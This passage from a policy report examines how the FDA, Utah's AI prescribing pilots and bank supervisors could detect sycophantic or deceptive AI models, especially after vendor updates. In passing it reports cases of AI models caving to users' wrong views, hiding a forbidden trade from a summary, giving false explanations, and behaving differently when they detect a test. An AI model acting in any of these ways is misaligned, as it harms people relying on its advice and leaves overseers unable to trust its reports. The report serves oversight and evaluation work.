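Even then, the test would be staged, and the model might recognize it. Some of the FDA's ideas for clinical confirmation would help with this. The agency lists five approaches, in rising order of rigor:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on records from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving that care.
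3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients as they use the device.

A shadow deployment, in which the model answers real cases but patients never see the answers, gives the model few clues that it is being tested. This makes it useful for catching models that behave differently when they detect a test. It is a poor test of sycophancy, though, because patients can't argue with answers they don't see. An actor playing a patient can argue with the model, and one who completes 12 conversations a day could finish 240 in a working month. That is enough to find a large effect but far too few to find rare deception.

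For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice." The panel is the better standard for detecting sycophancy, because doctors also give in to patients in practice. If the typical doctor prescribed a useless antibiotic to one in five insistent patients, a device that did the same would meet the median-clinician standard.

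### Watching the device after clearance

The FDA's three main suggestions for monitoring are repeated benchmarking, review of sampled conversations and checks for drift.

Repeated benchmarking uses the results from before clearance as the baseline, so an investigator no longer needs a working copy of the old model. Whether it catches a change depends on how often the benchmark runs. A benchmark run on one day each quarter would have had roughly a 5% chance of falling within the five days or so that the flattering version of GPT-4o was in use, while a nightly run would have had several chances to catch the change. Innolitics asked the FDA in October 2024 whether nightly tests would be enough to detect a cloud company's unannounced change to a model. One drawback of nightly tests is false alarms, about 18 a year for each behavior at the usual 5% threshold.

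Clinicians can't grade thousands of answers every night, so frequent testing needs an AI grader. The FDA would require all graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. That seems right, since a grader built on the same model might pass the same soothing answers. According to the minutes of the FDA's 2024 advisory committee meeting, Dr. Badano, an FDA scientist, similarly called for careful oversight of automated evaluation to prevent leakage between models.

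Independent clinicians could also read a sample of real conversations, which avoids staged tests. A random sample would waste most of their time. If they read 400 of the knee app's conversations a month and patients pushed for reassurance in 5% of them, only 20 would be useful. If an update doubled the rate at which the app gives in, from 10% to 20%, the reviewers would expect to find four failures instead of two, and would probably attribute the difference to chance. If they instead selected 400 conversations in which patients pushed for reassurance, they would expect 80 failures instead of 40. They would also need the action logs to find deception, because a false claim that the surgeon has the report looks normal in a transcript.

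A drift monitor could track the share of patients whom the app sends to their surgeon. If that share fell from 8% to 5% in the week after an update, the manufacturer would have a reason to investigate even if it didn't know about the update. But the patients might also have been healthier that week. Digital Health Insights lists changes in patients, data and the underlying model as possible causes of drift, and the monitor alone can't show which one is responsible. Deception might also cause no measurable drift.

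Current rules give manufacturers limited reason to monitor a model's behavior. After release, a design change triggers new verification under the FDA's quality rules, as Lenz points out, but a generative device's behavior may drift without any distinct design change. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

### A confidential file on the model

The FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to help it learn more about the models inside devices. A model's developer would submit information to the FDA in confidence, and device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it in MedTech Dive to the files that makers of gel capsules use for drugs, which let the FDA see how a capsule is made without showing the drug company. According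 to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

The FDA's list of what the file might contain includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails, the availability of audit logs and "update notification commitments." A notification commitment would help the knee app's manufacturer more than anything else in the file. With 60 days' notice of the warmer model, the manufacturer could have run its tests on the new version before any patient used it. The commitment would need to cover small changes as well as new releases, because OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update beforehand.

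The FDA could also use a file to learn things it cannot learn by testing a finished device. For example, it could ask whether the developer's training rewarded the model for leaving things out of its written reasoning, as Google's did in a small experiment. The published list does not mention this kind of training, or tests for sycophancy or deception, though a broad reading of "healthcare failure modes" could include sycophancy.

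Developers have little reason to take part, and the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose." Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, a promise to give notice could slow its releases, and a written list of known failures might be used against it in a lawsuit. Innolitics thinks a file could give developers a selling point, since it would make their customers' devices easier to clear. This would work best if several developers were competing for medical customers.

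The FDA also asks about contracts and technical controls that would let manufacturers detect and respond to model updates. This approach relies on manufacturers, which the agency already regulates. A large device company could perhaps negotiate a fixed version of the model and a notice period before updates, but a startup with one product may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### Should the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale?

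The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept weaker evidence before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, and that their advice varied widely.

Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can catch failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy for device companies, so it has an interest in this outcome, but its argument about versions is sound, because a trial of the knee app in March provides little evidence about a model that its developer releases in June.

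Patients bear the risk while the evidence is being collected. If the knee app wrongly reassured one patient in 200, and 20,000 patients used it before the first quarterly review, about 100 would have received dangerous advice by then. This approach also relies on manufacturers to keep looking for problems after they have permission to sell. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates.

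Physicians and hospitals have focused on who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, called for risk-based oversight. Neither position settles how much evidence should be required before a device is sold, although a doctor who can't inspect a model has good reason to want more.

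The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports rating devices by risk but wants clear criteria for placing them on the grid. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also wants the FDA to test specific tasks and drop the idea of general "competency." Narrower testing could make sycophancy easier or harder to detect. A task such as "responds correctly when a patient disputes the advice" is easy to test, but a manufacturer that wrote its own list of tasks might leave it out.

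Patient advocates have asked for more monitoring without offering to accept weaker premarket review in return. In 2024 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, proposed that the FDA either presume generative devices to be Class III or adopt comparably strict scrutiny, and that it add new monitoring requirements. MedTech Dive reported that during a 2025 consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while the device industry opposed universal monitoring requirements. If the FDA relaxed its premarket review and the industry prevailed, patients would have weaker review before sale and no universal monitoring requirements after it. Lenz adds that the FDA has long said it could accept postmarket data in place of some premarket evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

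Accepting weaker premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring after launch makes more sense for some failures than for others. A paired test for sycophancy is cheap to run and puts no patient at risk, so there is little reason to delay it until after launch. Changes in behavior caused by updates need monitoring because nobody can test a version that doesn't exist yet. For deception, weaker premarket evidence would be hard to justify unless the manufacturer kept action logs and gave the FDA access to them.

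## Who notices when a medical chatbot is not a regulated device?

The FDA can require tests of a chatbot only if it is legally a medical device, and most are not. Suppose the knee patient with the swollen calf asks ChatGPT instead of the cleared app. She adds that it's probably just the exercises, and ChatGPT suggests rest. Her risk of a blood clot is the same either way, but no one had to test ChatGPT on questions like hers or has to tell the FDA if she ends up in hospital.

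### How intended use draws the line

Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Two products built on the same model can therefore have different legal status. The knee app is a device because its manufacturer sells it to tell surgical patients when they need care. ChatGPT can answer the same question, but OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. A disclaimer doesn't always exempt a product from regulation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that labels, claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring even low-risk software under FDA oversight.

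In 2016 Congress exempted from medical device regulation some software that helps health professionals make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions, one of which rules out software that analyzes medical images or signals. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes another, which requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation and not rely primarily on the software.

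Like any duty to check an assistant's output, this condition protects less against sycophancy than against ordinary errors, because the doctor may be reviewing reasons the assistant gave to support the opinion she already held.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and its separate guidance on wellness products. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting AI innovation. They call the changes more than minor, while Cooley calls the decision-support changes incremental.

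The exemption doesn't cover advice for patients. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory," and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to such software when it meets the definition of a device. Read literally, the rules are stricter for a product that advises patients than for one that advises doctors. Those rules mostly don't apply to general chatbots because their developers don't offer them as medical products. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

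Wellness products offer companies another way to stay outside device review. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the 2026 guidance keeps the FDA's policy of not enforcing device requirements for low-risk wellness products. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space."

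Intended use is a defensible place to draw the line, because if the ability to discuss symptoms made software a device, the FDA would have to review every general-purpose model, and perhaps every update to one. But people rely on these models whatever their developers intend. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions, even though the models carry warnings against clinical use. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight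 of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

### General models that act like devices

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular models could be induced to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. Both readily did so across a range of clinical scenarios. The study's preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), adds that they did so despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines. Such instructions are an obvious way to keep a general assistant from acting as a regulated device, but they didn't work reliably here.

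The researchers set out to provoke this behavior, so their results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also tested whether the advice was device-like, not whether it was sycophantic. The 2026 diagnosis experiment described earlier comes closer, because it included the models behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and both sometimes adopted a patient's wrong diagnosis. Academic researchers ran both studies without a regulator requiring it, and nobody has to repeat them after the next model update.

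### Who has to report harm

For devices, the FDA relies heavily on adverse event reports. A manufacturer must file one, generally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Patients and individual doctors can report problems voluntarily.

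These duties apply only to devices. The knee app's manufacturer has to report a patient's death if the app contributes to it, but if ChatGPT gives the same advice with the same result, neither OpenAI nor the hospital has to file a device report. The patient's surgeon could report the death to the FDA voluntarily, but the form asks for details such as a model and serial number, and the surgeon is unlikely to know which version of ChatGPT the patient used, or even that she used it.

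Reports can be uninformative even when the law requires them. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviews 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. Handley and colleagues judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. A typical report describes an injury and a product, but evidence of sycophancy is in the exact words the patient and the model exchanged.

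### From a million conversations to ten reports

An example with invented rates shows how few failures might reach a regulator through voluntary reports. Suppose people have a million health conversations with a chatbot in a month.

| Step | Assumed rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | | 1,000,000 |
| The chatbot agrees with something harmful | 2% | 20,000 |
| The user recognizes the problem | 5% | 1,000 |
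| The user reports it | 1% | 10 |

Users report only one failure in 2,000. If they divide their reports among the company, the FDA, a state medical board and a consumer agency, each might receive two or three.

Ten reports a month would still be enough to reveal a large change if everything else stayed the same. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful agreement to 4%, so the average rises to 20 reports. A regulator that collected all the reports and investigated whenever it received 16 or more in a month would have about an 84% chance of noticing the change in the first month. It would also investigate in about one month in 20 when the rate had not changed.

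But the update may also make the chatbot more persuasive. If users then recognize only 2.5% of the failures instead of 5%, the regulator will again receive ten reports, even though twice as many users have been harmed. Reports can also rise without any change in the model. After a widely read news story about chatbots, users might report 3% of the problems they recognize, which would triple the number of reports.

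### Why users miss sycophancy

Users are less likely to recognize sycophancy than many other errors because it agrees with what they already think. Suppose the knee patient thinks her calf is sore only because of her exercises. If the chatbot wrongly tells her she needs an ambulance, she may check with her surgeon's office and learn that it was wrong. If it agrees with her and tells her to rest, she has no reason to check.

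Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users recognize 30% of the errors that contradict them and 5% of those that agree with them, and that they report 1% of the errors they recognize. If there are 20,000 errors of each kind, the first kind produces 60 reports and the second 10. A regulator that ranked problems by complaints would put sycophancy well below the errors that contradict users, although the two are equally common.

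The user often can't tell from the outcome either. Most sore calves get better, and a patient who rested and recovered will probably remember the chatbot as helpful. Even a patient who develops a clot may blame the surgery.

### What lawsuits bring to light

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license and putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals. In September another man sued, alleging that ChatGPT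 broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

No court has yet tested the allegations in either suit. The suits also show that private litigation reveals a failure only after someone suffers serious harm, connects it to the chatbot, keeps the conversation and finds a lawyer. A patient who merely saw a doctor three weeks late is unlikely to sue, even if thousands of others were delayed in the same way.

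A plaintiff has one advantage over a medical board, because a court can order a company to hand over relevant records. These might show which version of the chatbot answered, what its system prompt contained and what the company knew from testing. But the records arrive months or years after the conversation, and the lawyers will mainly want those that bear on their client's case. Winters could win without proving sycophancy, since bad advice may be enough. To prove sycophancy, his experts would need to run a paired test on the version he used. State governments have brought cases too, including a licensing suit by Pennsylvania.

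### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah has physicians check the decisions of medical AI instead of waiting for complaints. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to waive particular state rules for a company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The agency that normally enforces those rules must also sign the agreement. In return, the company accepts limits on what its AI may do and reports on the results.

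The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in October 2025. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of eligible drugs at 191. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally required physicians to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached one. Physicians would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must log every decision and report monthly how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals.

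The state later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. This was sensible, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills provide little evidence about antidepressants.

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went out. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the pilot itself. The department invited the board to examine the agreement rates instead.

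Those agreement rates depend heavily on what the reviewers compare. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. A high rate can also hide a rare failure. If an AI gives in to 2% of patients when it shouldn't, its agreement with physicians might fall from 98% to 96%, still above a 95% threshold.

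### What Nolla's review schedule could catch

In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI diagnose mild acne and issue new prescriptions for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says instead that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage and that the final stage requires only a monthly sample of at least 10%. It also says that a pilot can leave the first stage only after at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed safety exclusions "across hundreds of cases."

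Reviewing the first 500 patients' cases would provide far better evidence than voluntary reports. If the AI harmfully agreed with 2% of these patients, physicians who read every case carefully could find about ten failures, as many as the hypothetical reporting system found in a million conversations. They would also know how many cases they had read, so they could calculate a rate. If they found no failures, the rule of three described earlier implies that the true rate would probably be below 0.6%.

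Physicians could catch a wrong drug, a missed allergy or a rash that isn't acne. To catch sycophancy, they would need to see the photographs and the whole conversation. Suppose a patient has rosacea, which can look like acne, and insists that it is acne. If the AI gives in and writes "mild acne" in its summary, a physician who reads only the summary will probably approve the prescription. Physicians who also had the action logs could catch some false claims about what the AI had done.

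Fixed rules limit the damage the AI can do. It may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Updating the language model shouldn't change these rules, but like UpDoc's dosing rules, they work only if the model records patients' answers correctly.

The schedule is weakest after an update, because it is based on the number of patients treated and doesn't restart when the model changes. If the model changes after the AI has treated 2,000 people, the physicians' reviews of the first 500 apply to the old version, and physicians review only a sample of the new version's cases from the start. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, physicians read 10% of the cases, and the update raises the rate of harmful agreement from 1% to 5%. In the first week, about ten patients get harmful advice, and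 the sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. But a sample of that size from the old version would have had an 18% chance of including at least one failure, so a single case is only weak evidence that the update made the model worse.

After four weeks, the physicians have read 80 cases. If they treat three failures as a warning, they have about a 77% chance of noticing the change. By then, about 40 patients have received harmful advice. With monthly sampling, the physicians might not read any of these cases until the month is over. A smaller rise, from 1% to 2%, would probably go unnoticed for much longer.

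The obvious remedy is to restart full review whenever the model changes. Doctronic's agreement doesn't require this, although it provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings. For Nolla, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event brings back full physician review, according to the state's public account, which doesn't list model updates. Nolla's contract, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires written approval for changes to the company's proposal, so an update might need permission if the proposal specifies the model. The state also has independent auditors examine decision logs and test the safeguards. They could run paired sycophancy tests on each new version if the company told them about it.

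Physicians review every case at first, which is practical for 500 acne patients but not for a general chatbot with millions of users. Utah can demand these reviews only because the companies need relief from its licensing rules. A developer that offers a general assistant and disclaims medical use has no such reason to sign an agreement. Even in the pilots, it isn't fully clear who is responsible for mistakes. Each prescription goes out under a physician's license, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI shares that responsibility, mostly because the question hasn't been brought to them.

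## Can financial supervisors find the failure with model-risk methods?

Bank examiners mostly check whether a bank has tested its own models, and they rarely read its conversations with customers. The testing practices, called model risk management, work well when a model predicts an outcome the bank can later observe, such as whether a borrower defaults on a loan. A customer-advice assistant usually makes no such predictions. The main US guidance on model risk has also excluded generative AI since April 2026.

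### The 2011 method

For 15 years, American banks followed the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks trusted models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a panic. The guidance divides model validation into three parts.

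Validators first check whether the model's design makes sense, which they call conceptual soundness. For a credit score, they ask why each variable is included and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's own. They also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes by a reasonable amount.

Once the model is in use, the bank uses ongoing monitoring to check that it still runs as designed. The bank logs every change to the code, compares the model's estimates with another model's (benchmarking), and counts how often staff override it. If loan officers keep overriding the model's scores and turn out to be right, the model probably needs work.

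Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the model's builders did not use to develop it.

All this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge," criticism from people who have the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognize them and the influence to get them fixed. In general, they should not be the people who built the model or who use it. Banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

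### An extra 150 defaults

Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year. The bank expects 300 defaults and gets 450, or 4.5%. If borrowers default independently of each other, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

The extra 150 defaults are almost nine standard deviations, far too many to be bad luck.

Borrowers don't default independently, though, because a recession hurts many of them at once. Suppose the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 100 defaults. The combined standard deviation is then √(17² + 100²) ≈ 101, and 150 extra defaults could be the result of a bad year. To find out, the bank compares its results with other lenders' results. If similar borrowers elsewhere defaulted at the usual rate, the economy probably didn't cause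 the extra defaults.

Next, the bank looks for the source of the extra defaults. Of the 10,000 loans, 8,000 came through branches, where the model predicted 240 defaults and 250 occurred. The other 2,000 came through a new online broker, where the model predicted 60 defaults but 200 occurred. Almost all of the extra defaults therefore came from the broker's loans, perhaps because the broker's applicants overstate their incomes. The bank's change log records which version of the model scored those loans.

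The bank has now noticed the problem, established a pattern and traced it, and an examiner could check the work with a spreadsheet. The full results took a year, but missed first payments would have given a warning within a month or two.

### The same steps for a chatbot

Suppose the bank also has a customer-advice assistant built on another company's general-purpose model. That company updates the model, and the assistant starts agreeing more readily with customers who want to borrow against their homes to buy shares.

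A bank can do only a limited review of a language model's conceptual soundness. Its credit team can justify each of the 20 variables in its score, but nobody at the bank can justify each of a language model's billions of weights. The developer may not disclose its training data or the human ratings that shaped the model's answers. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected vendors to withhold some information, and advised banks to ask for evidence about a product's design, test results and limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when the code wasn't available. The bank can at least keep a record of its own system prompt, filters and documents.

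Monitoring is difficult because customers can type anything. If a validator described conversations by just ten features, such as the customer's age, mood and stated opinion, and each feature had three possible values, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 kinds of conversation. Benchmarking against another developer's model may not reveal the failure, because if both developers trained on ratings that favored agreement, both models may agree with the customer and so give matching answers. Customers also don't produce anything like a loan officer's overrides, since a customer who likes an answer has no reason to reject it.

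Outcomes analysis has the most serious problem because a conversation has no single outcome to compare with a prediction, though the bank could try several substitutes.

| Possible measure | Likely effect of a more sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction | It rises |
| Loans sold | They rise |
| Complaints | They hardly change until customers lose money |
| Customers' gains and losses | They depend mostly on the market, months or years later |
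| Accuracy about fees and interest rates | It hardly changes |

A bank that relied on the first two measures could conclude that the update had improved the assistant. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users in a small trial had liked it.

Effective challenge is also harder to arrange. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. This applies to a lending department whose assistant encourages borrowing, and to a customer who gets the answer she hoped for. Independent validators have better incentives, but they may know little about testing language models. Their influence is also limited, because they can have the assistant switched off but can't make the developer retrain the model.

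Some model-risk methods still work. A paired test for sycophancy is a sensitivity analysis that varies the customer's opinion. SR 11-7 also recommended running an adjusted model alongside the original before replacing it. For a language model, this is a regression test, which the bank has to run before the developer retires the old version.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to verify that reports derived from a model's output were accurate and complete, which could catch some deception. Comparing the trading agent's daily summary with the bank's trading records would expose the forbidden trade it left out, though the bank would still need the agent's logs to show that the omission was deliberate. The same check would not have caught GPT-4's false explanation in the insider-trading experiment, because trading records don't show why a trade was made.

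### What the agencies changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance keeps conceptual soundness, monitoring, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, but it drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

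SR 26-2 limits the word "model" to methods that produce quantitative estimates. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving both to a bank's general risk management, but it does not exclude other kinds of AI.

On a strict reading, SR 11-7 didn't cover chatbots either, because it applied only to models with quantitative output. But the new exclusion depends on the technology rather than the output. If a bank used a language model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, it could back-test those estimates as in the earlier example. The new guidance still wouldn't apply, although it would apply to an older kind of model that produced the same estimates.

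The agencies also made it harder for an examiner to act on a weakness. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its assistant for sycophancy would have to show that the omission was unsafe or illegal, which is hard to do when customers are happy with the chatbot.

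The OCC also rescinded its *Model Risk Management* examination booklet and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Examiners therefore lost some of their own instructions, in addition to the guidance that banks had followed.

### Was it right to leave generative AI out?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a May 2026 speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She also said the Federal Reserve expects other risk-management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI without discouraging innovation.

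Banks had complained about the old guidance but had also praised it. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), a trade group, told the White House's science office that clarifying the guidance would make AI easier to adopt. The group also called it an effective foundation for managing model risk, even as banks added AI to their operations.

An American Banker opinion piece on the change accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful projects, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The old guidance assumed that each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and nobody may be responsible for the result. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the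 agencies left generative AI out because it was changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it.

State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The agencies have a good case that back-testing doesn't suit a chatbot. Their case against the rest of the method is weaker, since paired tests and comparisons between versions work on text. Rapid change is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but also a reason to retest a model whenever it changes. The agencies could have kept just the expectation that banks retest, without specifying how.

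### What examiners ask in the meantime

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would let them collect evidence before deciding whether to impose any rules. By early December 2026, more than seven months later, they appear not to have published it. The CFPB's similarly named *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* dates from 2021, before ChatGPT.

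The OCC and the Federal Reserve have asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, according to *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. They also ask what data the tools can reach, who can intervene, whether the bank has a "kill switch," and what it would do if a vendor failed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October examiners were also asking about Chinese-developed technology and banks' ability to control increasingly autonomous systems.

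These questions are sensible but mostly about control. An examiner can learn from the answers that the bank is able to switch its assistant off, but not whether anyone at the bank would notice a reason to do so.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers ordinary AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order that autumn. The framework has 16 components, from vendor risk to internal audit. The OCC says that it prepared the text with help from AI and that a person reviewed and approved it.

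Several parts of the framework would help examiners detect an update shift. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may reassess an AI system after a material change, and may adapt its validation to models whose answers vary or that a vendor updates continuously. Besides average performance, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC also lets a bank classify risk by the consequences of a failure instead of how sophisticated the technology is, which makes more sense than the distinction the agencies drew in April. Its executive summary mentions outputs that are not "fit for purpose," which could include sycophancy, but it names neither sycophancy nor deception.

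An examiner could use the framework to ask the bank for its test results from before and after the last model update, but the bank may not have any. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with the framework, which creates no new expectations for them (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). A separate proposal on managing vendors, open for comment until December 16, is also non-binding (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

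Examiners may also have less opportunity to ask. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the head of the OCC is limiting the number of days examiners can spend at a bank. An examiner with a few days on site will probably read the bank's policies before its chat transcripts. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that regulators have also set a higher threshold for criticizing banks, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged them to reverse this because of risks from AI.

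Examiners also cannot count on banks to report failures. A Wolters Kluwer study found that most banks are unprepared to stop or report an AI model that has gone out of control (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*).

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group gave examiners new tools in September 2026 by publishing questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. Many of the banks they supervise fall well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2.

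### Rules in Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have mostly chosen definitions that include generative models.

| Rule or program | Does it cover generative models? | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | No | Mainly banks above $30 billion, since April 2026 |
| Bank of England, SS1/23 | Yes, on a plain reading | Banks with approval to use their own models for capital requirements, since May 2024 |
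| UK Financial Conduct Authority, AI Live Testing | Yes | Firms that volunteer, since late 2025 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Yes, on a plain reading | Federally regulated banks and insurers, from May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Yes, by name, including agents | All financial institutions, as proposed in November 2025 |

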